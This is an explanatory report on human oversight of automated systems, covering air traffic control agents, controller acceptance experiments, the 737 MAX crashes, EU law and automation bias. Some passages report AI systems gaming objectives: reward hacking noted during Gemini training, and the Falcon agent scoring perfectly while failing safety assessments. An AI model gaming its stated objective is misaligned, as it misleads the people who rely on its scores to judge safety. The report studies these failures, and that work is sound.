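There is some evidence that experts can judge unfamiliar ways of controlling traffic. Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade 19 half-hour simulations, some by human trainees and some by the agents Hawk and Falcon, with at least seven instructors grading each. Their rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59, and were as consistent for the agents as for the trainees. This is encouraging because Falcon, which searches for efficient paths, often departs from the techniques instructors teach.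 But agreement does not prove that the instructors were right. They also graded whole sessions after watching them to the end, with no traffic of their own to handle, whereas the controller must judge a single plan before it is carried out.

### Meeting the objective and missing its purpose

Some solutions are unfamiliar because the system meets its stated objective in a way nobody intended. People rarely state an objective in full because they expect a colleague to fill in the rest. A program searching for the best score will also evaluate options that a colleague would dismiss as missing the point. Google observed one example, reward hacking, while training Gemini.

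Project Bluebird, the British research programme behind Hawk and Falcon, documented a milder case in January 2025. Falcon's aims included keeping aircraft safely apart and getting each one efficiently to its agreed exit point. The assessor found no losses of separation in its exercises, but graded its safety unsatisfactory because in several situations "safety was not ensured". Under the standard, controllers should leave aircraft safe even if a pilot responds late or the wind changes. Two aircraft due to pass 6 nautical miles apart satisfy the 5-mile minimum, but a crew might start a turn 30 seconds late, and an airliner at 450 knots covers nearly 4 miles in that time.

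Falcon did perfectly on exit conditions, which its developers had written in as a fixed requirement, but failed the assessments of safety, planning and controlling technique. Optimisation alone may not be to blame, since Hawk, which follows rules taken from experts, also kept aircraft apart throughout but failed six times to ensure that they would stay apart. In August 2025, after revisions, Hawk passed every category except safety.

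The instructors found the fault because they knew what the separation minimum was for. Both agents would have scored perfectly on a count of lost separations. Carvell and colleagues plan to turn the instructors' comments into better numerical objectives. That should close the gaps the instructors noticed, but a more capable optimiser may find others.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

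*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment by a European project called MUFASA that tested how much conformance matters to controllers. Sixteen professionals from the Shannon control centre in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. The researchers recorded their solutions, then disguised the scenarios by rotating the traffic and renaming the waypoints. About two weeks later, the same controllers handled the disguised scenarios with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but safe solution. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory.

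They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Nobody reported recognising the replays.

Controllers rejected more than four in ten of their colleagues' solutions, even though every solution worked and came from someone at the same centre. An algorithm's best plan may depart much further from a controller's habits than a colleague's does.

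Controllers rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own solutions when they thought a machine had proposed them. *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page for the project, gives the number of rejections as 61 of 256, while Westin's thesis gives 64. If controllers had a single fixed plan for each conflict and judged advice only by that plan, they should hardly ever have rejected their own solutions.

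The controllers may have solved the same conflict differently on different days, distrusted automation, or disliked advice from anyone. In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the cause in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a study of 14 Swedish controllers, five of them experienced and nine in training. They examined the controllers' consistency, the supposed source of the advice, and the display.

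To test their consistency, all 14 controllers solved the same conflict, two aircraft crossing at a right angle, four times among other scenarios that disguised the repetition. Ten were consistent by at least one of the researchers' four definitions, but the number depended heavily on the definition. Seven always turned an aircraft to the right, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Seven always sent aircraft A behind B. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse. Even a controller's own stated preference can be a poor guide to what they will do.

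To test whether the source of advice mattered, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, so acceptance rates could hardly be compared by source. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as somewhat safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. Some also admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

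The nine trainees compared two displays. One showed which headings were safe at an aircraft's current speed, and the other showed safe combinations of heading and speed. They found the second display more cluttered but said it helped them understand the reasons for a solution. They accepted advisories equally often with both displays. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

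Inconsistency is the best supported of the three explanations, but the study was too small to rule out the others. If it is right, it also weakens the comparison test, because the plan an operator compares an advisory with may change from one week to the next.

### Personal, average and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with advice from computer models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that advised turning one of two conflicting aircraft.

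The experiment combined three levels of conformance with three levels of transparency. The advice followed the controller's own habits, the average habits of the group, or an optimised model that ignored human preferences and sought short detours. The display showed the advised heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a text explanation that stated how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

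The effects of conformance were inconsistent. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with the personal and group advice than with the optimised advice. In the other, they preferred both the personal and optimised advice to the group advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed most with the optimised advice and rated it as more like their own solutions than the personal advice modelled on them.

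The personal models were probably part of the problem. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they built the models by hand from patterns in each person's solutions. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for the aircraft to pass 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the scenario. In Sweden it came late and aimed for more than 10 nautical miles, and controllers often reduced the gap.

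More transparency had no overall effect on the controllers' responses, and the trend was slightly negative. The researchers suggest that controllers who can see the planned distance can also see that it differs from the one they would have chosen. When the researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual distance was to the optimised advice, the closer half tended to respond more favourably. This finding is tentative because the groups contained only seven or nine people and one of the many comparisons went the other way. But it offers a plausible reason why an explanation can lower acceptance even when it makes the advice clearer.

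MAHALO tested controllers' preferences about distance, timing and direction more than their responses to unfamiliar solutions. Any controller would think of turning one of the two aircraft in a conflict. Neither MAHALO nor MUFASA presented a plan like slowing aircraft C, which is outside the conflict, so the effect of a truly unfamiliar solution on acceptance can still only be inferred.

### What acceptance rates cannot show

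Acceptance rate is also a poor measure of how well a controller supervises the system. Suppose a system gives 100 advisories, 80 good and 20 bad, and two controllers each accept 75 of them. The first accepts only good ones and makes five mistakes, by refusing the other five good ones. The second accepts 55 good ones and all 20 bad ones, and makes 45 mistakes.

An experiment has to include bad advice to tell these two controllers apart, and MUFASA included none. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. Rejecting an advisory therefore expressed a preference, and the controllers had no chance to catch an error. MAHALO recorded how far controllers changed the planned distance between aircraft, but not whether the change was an improvement.

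In another MUFASA result, controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. Westin suspects that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice, in which case the higher rate is a concern. The rates alone cannot show whether this happened or whether controllers welcomed the aid more when they needed it more.

Refusing good advice is not always a mistake, because the controller's own plan may be just as good. A fairer test would simulate the same traffic twice, once with the advisory and once with the controller's alternative, and compare safety, delay and workload. This report later covers experiments that do include wrong advice and the automation bias they reveal.

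### Learning what to expect of Hawk and Falcon

Controllers already work with tools they do not fully trust. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed British control rooms and talked with 12 controllers. One said that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged were false, and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another said a tool was "spot on" 90% of the time and knew from experience when to be careful. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, add that controllers compare tools with one another, share experiences with colleagues and learn in training never to rely solely on the tools.

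Wood and Rebera want operators of opaque systems to develop this kind of familiarity, which may be harder to acquire with plans than with alerts. A controller can watch two aircraft that a tool has flagged and see that they were never going to come close. But a controller who refuses to slow C never sees what slowing it would have done, and one who refuses every odd plan never learns which ones are good.

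Project Bluebird has begun to study how controllers make sense of an agent's plans. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. The display highlighted which other aircraft the agent treated as relevant to any given aircraft, and it showed Falcon's complete plans. Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, so the controllers had to infer its intentions from its past actions.

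The controllers found the rule-based Hawk easier to interpret than the optimising Falcon, even though Falcon showed them more. One reason may be that Falcon looks for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector, identifies the aircraft that affect that path, then the aircraft that affect those, and optimises all of their paths together. A distant aircraft like C could become part of a plan this way. One controller appreciated seeing what Falcon intended to do with all the other flights, but called it "a lot to interpret".

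The controllers still could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to one aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. They also thought it was overcautious about a faster aircraft gaining on a slower one by only 12 knots. These remarks suggest that the display helped them find specific faults, but it did not make them trust the agents, which they often judged to fall short of good controlling.

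These findings are preliminary and come from people who were watching and had no traffic to control. They also do not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because the two agents differ in methods, displays and decision quality. Another proposal, in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), is to let controllers replay an agent's decisions, one of several designs discussed later.

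### Losing the picture of the traffic

An unfamiliar plan can cause trouble even if it is good and the controller accepts it. Controllers keep a mental picture of where each aircraft is, where it is going and what they intend to do with it. A plan they devise themselves is already part of that picture, but they have to add a plan supplied by a system, including the reason for each step.

Suppose the controller slows C as advised, and two minutes later a thunderstorm forces C to turn. A controller who knows that C was making room for A to climb will see at once that A and B need a new plan, but to one who doesn't, the turn looks like a minor problem with a distant aircraft. To take over, that controller has to work out both the purpose of the system's advice and a new plan in whatever time remains.

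The experienced controllers in Hurter and colleagues' experiment were reluctant to accept solutions that were not their own because they feared losing time trying to understand them. One said that he might be "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly. Participants, most often students, also said that a plan unlike theirs made them think twice or doubt their own. The experienced controllers tended to keep their own solution unless the other was better, while students gave both equal weight. Experts may therefore reject a good solution because it is unfamiliar, and beginners may abandon a good plan of their own when they are shown a different one.

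The algorithm in that experiment tended to move few aircraft, whereas the experienced controllers preferred to spread the changes over several flights so that no single flight was disrupted too much. The controllers found the algorithm's plans unfamiliar because the plans served a different aim.

All of this evidence comes from interviews after a simulation in which participants solved one conflict at a time, with little training on the tool. Nobody measured how well they recovered from a failed plan. To measure that, researchers would have to interrupt familiar and unfamiliar plans halfway through and compare how quickly and safely controllers took over.

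### Should systems solve problems as their operators do?

The risk that controllers will lose the picture of the traffic is a good argument for conformance. If a plan is close to what the controller would have done, they can understand it quickly and continue it if the system fails. Controllers rely on similar familiarity when they work with each other. Procter and Rouncefield found that they use more shortcuts and unspoken agreements with colleagues whose style they know, and are more explicit and cautious with those they know less well.

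Conformance may do little harm where there is no single best solution. For example, a few degrees more or less in a turn is often a matter of taste. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) recommend taking the controller's preferences into account in such cases in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, a set of guidelines based on MAHALO. Conformance may also help in the first months of a new system, because controllers have to use a system before they will trust it but may be unwilling to use one they don't yet trust.

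But a system that copies people also copies their habits and errors, such as the longer routes for one small airline in the earlier example. Westin warns that personalised systems can affect operators' acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. This is a serious drawback in a safeguard that relies on operators to notice mistakes.

The MAHALO guidelines show how easily a familiar solution can be mistaken for a correct one. They sort systems by conformance and transparency, and describe a highly conforming but opaque system as "doing the right thing" for reasons the user does not understand. They conclude that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing. But conformance establishes only that the system does what the controller would have done. The scheme omits familiar solutions that are wrong, even though an explanation might be the controller's only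 chance of noticing the error.

Automation that copies people can also produce unfamiliar solutions. The bad advice to slow C came from copying what controllers used to do, and it became strange only when the old procedure ended.

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a system look for the best solution rather than merely mimic people, adjust that solution to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain why it is better when it goes against those preferences. They also recommend showing the advisory before the controller has decided what to do. This prevents the advisory from conflicting with a decision the controller has already made, but the controller may then have no plan of their own to compare with it.

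In their 2015 paper, Westin and colleagues proposed introducing new systems with high conformance and gradually reducing it as trust grows, so that controllers eventually learn better solutions from the system. But the controllers would have built their trust on solutions they could easily check. After a hundred familiar turns that worked, they would have good evidence that the next one will work but only weak evidence that slowing C will. The proposal would be safer if controllers also practised on unfamiliar plans, both good and bad, in a simulator and learned after each one whether it was good.

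## What a person needs in order to intervene

A controller who recognises a bad plan still has to do something about it, and much of what organisations call human control does not amount to intervention.

A person who has no way to affect the system can only watch the harm happen. A signature records that someone looked at the case, but it amounts to control only if that person could have refused to sign and refusing would have changed the outcome. Dutch officials manually reviewed the childcare-benefit applications with the highest risk scores, but their reviews did little to protect the families.

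Vetoing an automated solution is enough when it is safe to do nothing instead. If a British benefits employee disagrees with a fraud flag, the department pays the advance and no further decision is needed. But an air traffic controller who rejects a solution for two converging aircraft also needs another way to keep them apart.

A stop button halts the whole system, which suits a factory robot because a stationary robot rarely hurts anyone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can pause an aircraft in flight. A controller who switched off a system guiding twenty flights would have to take over all twenty at once. Repairing the system, as the makers of the US health algorithm did when they changed its label, helps only in later cases.

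Gaube and colleagues define intervention more broadly, to include flagging a case or passing it to somebody else. These are better seen as requests for an intervention, because the solution stays in force until somebody responds. For a controller who doubts an advisory, Gaube and colleagues list options including overriding it, modifying it, checking with a pilot or supervisor, switching off part of the system and calling technical support. Calling technical support will not separate aircraft A and B when they are a few minutes apart.

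### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. It defines a person's oversight as effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a robot may need a stop button, while a member of a university admissions committee may only need to be able to disregard the system's ranking and report problems to its maker. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default.

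Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The person has to know that a risk exists, which interventions are available and what each would do, but they don't need perfect knowledge. The controller can deal with the bad advice about C without learning about the withdrawn procedure if they see that A and B will stay in conflict and know a turn that would separate them. Opacity therefore prevents an intervention only if the controller has no other way to discover the danger.

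Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex still counts as self-controlled.

A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to the interests of everyone affected. A racist overseeing university admissions might have the other three qualities and use them to reject good applicants. More ordinary conflicts also matter. A recruiter may have to prevent unfairness and also invite only the candidates who look best on paper, and an employee who must write a report after every override may decide that overriding isn't worth the trouble. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025)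 argues that designers cannot prevent ill will but can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

The conditions are demanding because a person needs all four at once. If each held independently in 90% of critical cases, all four would hold in only about 66% (0.9⁴). In reality they are connected, since a tired operator is likely to lose both attention and knowledge of the situation. Failures would therefore overlap, and the joint figure would be somewhat higher.

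This definition comes from conceptual analysis, and it leaves "sufficient" vague. If an operator has sufficient knowledge only when they know enough to succeed, it is hard to tell beforehand whether a particular operator has it. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness by arguing that different jobs require different amounts of knowledge and power. That is reasonable for a general definition, but an organisation would have to make it measurable, for example as the share of bad advisories that controllers replace in time in a simulator.

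A lack of time can undermine the four conditions, although time is not one of them. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override available for only a split second gives the operator no real power.

### The last time to decide

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe how operators of power grids deal with this limit. Every action has a last time to decide, which is the latest moment at which it can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

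last time to decide = deadline − lead time.

An action's lead time is how long it takes to work. Suppose an overloaded power line is heating up, and an automatic device will disconnect it in 20 minutes. If a reserve power station needs 15 minutes to start, the engineer has 5 minutes to choose it. If rerouting the current takes 2 minutes, the engineer has 18 minutes to choose that instead.

The same calculation applies to A and B. Suppose the controller accepted the bad advice to slow C and waited. About eight of the original ten minutes have passed, and A and B are now 30 nautical miles apart, flying head-on at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute, so they will cover the 25 miles to the 5-mile limit in 100 seconds.

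The controller has less than 100 seconds to decide, because the aircraft need room to turn away from each other. If they fly at equal speeds and one turns by an angle θ when they are d miles apart, they will pass d × sin(θ/2) miles apart. If both turn right by θ, they will pass d × sin θ miles apart. To pass 5 miles apart when only one aircraft turns, by 30 degrees, it must complete its turn while they are still 19.3 miles apart, which leaves 43 seconds. If both turn by 30 degrees, they must complete their turns by the time they are 10 miles apart, which leaves 80 seconds.

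The remaining times are illustrative assumptions. Each radio instruction takes 10 seconds, including the pilot's reply. The crew then needs 20 seconds to respond and complete a turn. For simplicity, the aircraft is assumed to fly straight during those 20 seconds. For a descent, the crew needs 10 seconds to respond, and the aircraft then takes 30 seconds to descend 1,000 feet.

| Action | Must be complete after | Radio and manoeuvre | Last time to decide |
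|---|---|---|---|
| A turns 30 degrees | 43 seconds | 30 seconds | 13 seconds |
| A and B both turn 30 degrees | 80 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| A descends 1,000 feet | 100 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |

Suppose the controller takes 10 seconds to notice that the conflict is still there, 15 seconds to understand why the system's plan is not solving it, and 20 seconds to find and check another plan. After those 45 seconds, both options that involve turning have expired. Only the descent is left, and 5 seconds remain to use it. If another aircraft is flying just below A, the controller cannot use the descent either. Turning both aircraft at that point would still prevent a collision, but they would pass about 4.4 miles apart, below the required minimum.

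A controller who already had their own backup plan would be ready after 25 seconds and could turn both aircraft with 15 seconds to spare. Without such a plan, vetoing the advice about C at that point would make no difference, because slowing C would not separate A and B anyway. In general, a veto is useless if the danger exists regardless of the system's solution and there is too little time to find and carry out another one.

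Real controllers usually act much earlier than this and have warning tools. Airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that tells crews to climb or descend if a collision is seconds away. But these safeguards do not change the controller's time calculation.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how an operator can have a way to stop a system and still fail to stop it. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

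MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157 people.

Pilots had two ways to intervene. Switches on the control column moved the stabiliser back, but if the false reading continued, MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. Two other switches cut electric power to the stabiliser, which stopped MCAS completely.

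The Lion Air crew had causal power and wanted to save the aircraft, but they lacked knowledge. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' flight manuals, so the crew did not know the software existed. Boeing expected pilots to treat an unintended MCAS activation as a familiar stabiliser fault and respond within about four seconds. In the Lion Air cockpit, the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and disagreement between the airspeed displays. US congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than twenty times but never used the cutoff switches.

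Still, a different crew had intervened successfully the previous evening, when the same aircraft had the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Time and the third pilot may have helped, but one flight isn't enough to tell how much either contributed.

The Ethiopian crew knew more, since Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the cutoff switches after the first crash. They used the switches, but then had to move the stabiliser back by turning a wheel by hand. The crew had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The cutoff had stopped the software without giving the pilots a workable way to recover. The electric power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. Investigators disagreed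 about how much the crew's actions contributed, and American and French officials argued that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to them.

These crashes are weak evidence about the particular faults of trained systems. MCAS applied a rule to a false measurement. It had not learned a shortcut from past flights, and its data were not biased. The pilots could also feel the nose going down, so they did not have to judge whether an odd plan might be brilliant. The controller would get no such signal from the bad advice about C.

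The Lion Air crash is evidence that engineers' understanding of a system does not help the person who has to control it. Engineers could explain every step of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and its rules were far simpler than a neural network. It was still opaque to the Lion Air crew because nobody had told them about it. Replacing a trained system with one whose rules people can read would therefore not guarantee that operators could intervene.

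A system is easier to repair when engineers can read its rules. Boeing changed MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and activate only once per event, and the FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020 after grounding it for about twenty months. Engineers who find a shortcut in a neural network may have no single rule to rewrite.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

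The crew who landed the Lion Air aircraft safely did not record in its log that they had used the cutoff switches, which solved the problem for that flight. Indonesian investigators listed this omission as a contributing factor, because neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew what had worked.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers that need to exchange such information. Real-time oversight deals with individual solutions before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or how people work with it. Compliance oversight makes sure the organisation follows laws, contracts and safety standards. The table applies their air traffic example to the advice about C.

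| Layer | People | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and supervisors | Turn A and B, or switch off the function in that sector |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, engineers and data scientists | Trace the bad advice to the withdrawn procedure and retrain the system |
| Compliance | Safety officers and auditors | Demand evidence and suspend the system until it is safe |

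The controller can act within seconds but sees few cases. Engineers can find the pattern, though perhaps only weeks later. Their review is essential when the data is biased, as the earlier example of the benefits officer showed.

Neither layer can replace the other. Suppose that ten times a day the system advises slowing a flight on C's route for the wrong reason, and engineers review its performance every two weeks. It will give 140 bad advisories between reviews. If controllers reject 90% of them, they will still accept 14.

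The engineers will also need to know why controllers rejected the other solutions. A rejection may only mean that the controller preferred another turn, as in the MUFASA experiment. A short note such as "does not separate A and B" would be far more useful, if the controller has time to write it after the conflict is over.

Gaube and colleagues developed the framework at a research seminar in 2025 and applied it to written examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling in their template revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise can expose gaps in a plan, but it did not measure whether organisations that use the framework prevent more harm. Adding layers of oversight may even create more of these gaps unless someone is clearly responsible for acting on each report.

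### Legal duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of these conditions into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and migration. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Article 14 requires the people overseeing the system to be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

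Sterz and colleagues find causal power, knowledge and self-control in these requirements, but little about intentions. They also criticise the list as uneven, since it specifies a stop button but leaves "understanding" vague and singles out automation bias among many psychological problems. It covers the interpretation of outputs but does not mention inputs. This omission could matter a great deal; false sensor readings, for example, triggered MCAS.

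The article also does not specify how much time the person must have or require a replacement solution to be ready. Its duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a regulator could take both into account. But a provider could install a stop button and leave the operator 13 seconds to think. Technical standards may settle some of this, and courts will have to decide whether oversight was effective in a particular case.

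For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 80% of false matches, only 4% would get past both. But two people comparing the same two similar faces may easily make the same mistake, so the real protection is probably weaker. The law also allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

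Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the act classifies as high-risk by their use, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without meeting Article 14.

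The Omnibus works less directly in aviation. When the EU adopts certain rules on AI safety components under its aviation law, it must take the AI Act's requirements into account, alongside aviation's own approval rules.

People required to oversee an AI system may lack the information to do so. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to examine hiring systems built on another company's general-purpose model. The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for its compliance but may not get the necessary technical details from the model's developer. The employer then struggles to oversee the system too, and its recruiters have little idea when to use their authority to override a ranking.

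Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

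In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule and for giving drivers too little information. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. Uber's system had suspended accounts over suspected fraud and suspended or permanently closed accounts over low customer ratings. These decisions stopped drivers from earning money on the platform, and the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in them.

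Uber rejects the decision and plans to appeal. According to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026), the company says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. A review after a suspension might restore the account, but the driver would already have lost income. In the terms used above, such a review is a later repair of one decision, and it helps only drivers who know about it and ask for it.

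The case does not settle how much a person must do, because the authority found no human involvement. Adding an employee who approves every suspension in two seconds would not necessarily change the result. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Dutch guidance already rules out a "rubber stamp". It also reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents surveyed did not know they had a right to human intervention. A European Commission proposal would change Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions.

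### Responsibility without control

Some researchers think that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the operator similarly protects the system's makers and its reputation.

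In April 2019, after the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's chief executive said that the pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures in some cases. That may have been true, but the procedures relied on pilots recognising an unfamiliar failure in seconds while several warnings distracted them.

The legal scholar Ben Green took the criticism further in a 2022 article on government algorithms. He examined 41 policies from around the world and argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require. If so, adding a person provides false reassurance and may help an agency justify a system that would otherwise be unacceptable. Even when the agency says that an official makes the final decision, the official can say that the system recommended it. Sterz and colleagues summarise the alternative as oversight by institutions, which requires evidence that people can supervise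 a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions. An organisation may escape the restriction by adding a human reviewer, so it has a reason to add one even if the review accomplishes little. Regulators can reject sham reviews, but they have to look at how reviewers work, because a signed approval looks the same whether the official was careful or hurried.

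Sterz and colleagues warn against giving up on human oversight because of such failures. They accept that the evidence is mixed, but cite cases in which people identified a system's errors and research on how to help people do so. They argue that the debate first needs a clear account of what makes oversight effective, and that much of the oversight critics attack would not meet the four conditions they propose.

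Their definition also offers an answer to Elish's objection. They argue that people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, enough knowledge and self-control. A controller who had no chance to find another plan in time would not be to blame for the loss of separation, but the company that supplied the system or the managers who set up the job that way might be. If the controller and the managers could each have prevented the harm, they would share responsibility.

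This is a good standard for assigning blame, but employers and courts do not have to use it, and Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility differ from theirs. Operators' feelings seem to match this standard at least partly. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. That may be fair to operators, but those who feel unconnected to the outcome may also pay less attention to preventing it.

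Green and Sterz's team both reject oversight that exists only on paper, but they differ on what to do while the evidence is uncertain. Green would have the organisation prove beforehand that its staff can supervise the system, while Sterz and colleagues want to keep oversight as a safeguard and improve it. Green's demand seems right where a failure could kill people or take away their income, because the organisation can run the necessary test and the operator usually cannot. For example, an air traffic service could give its controllers advisories it knows are bad in a simulator and record how many they replace in time. If most controllers act too late, the service has no good reason to blame a controller who later does the same on duty.

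## Do people catch wrong outputs?

Whether an organisation should have to prove that its staff can supervise a system depends partly on how often people catch wrong solutions. Researchers have mostly studied this by knowingly giving people wrong or biased advice.

### Automation bias and its opposite

People with automation bias may follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking at the evidence. For example, a radiologist might notice a suspicious shadow but report the scan as clear because the program found nothing, or barely look at the scan because the program has already checked it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea of automation bias to aviation research.

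The opposite error is undue rejection, where people discard a machine's advice even though the evidence they have favours it. Researchers often call this algorithm aversion.

A single mistake doesn't prove automation bias. If a system is right 98% of the time and nothing suggests that a particular solution is wrong, an operator who follows it has acted reasonably, even if the result is bad. To demonstrate the bias, a researcher has to show that people had better evidence available, or that they would have decided better without the machine.

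### Ability and readiness

Suppose a system produces 1,000 solutions, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The reviewer then makes 14 correct overrides and 98 needless ones, so only one override in eight is correct. This happens even though the reviewer is seven times as likely to override a wrong solution as a right one, because there are 49 times as many right solutions.

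Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates two qualities in such a reviewer. One is the ability to tell wrong solutions from right ones. The other is the readiness to override, whatever the solution. Let H be the share of wrong solutions the reviewer overrides and F the share of right ones. Then

ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)  
reluctance: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.7) = 0.52 and z(0.1) = −1.28. For this reviewer, d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 0.4. A d′ of zero would mean the reviewer overrides right and wrong solutions equally often. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards leaving solutions alone.

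The table applies the formulas to other reviewers of the same 1,000 solutions.

| Reviewer | Wrong solutions overridden (of 20) | Right solutions overridden (of 980) | Share of overrides that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1.8, reluctant | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| d′ = 1.8, as in the example | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |
| d′ = 1.8, ready to override | 18 | 294 | 6% |
| d′ = 3, reluctant | 17 | 20 | 46% |

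When a manager tells staff to be more critical, they may only become more willing to override solutions. In the table, staff who are more willing to override catch four more wrong solutions but also make 196 more needless overrides. Staff who are better at telling wrong solutions from right ones catch more errors without adding needless overrides, but this requires better evidence or more skill.

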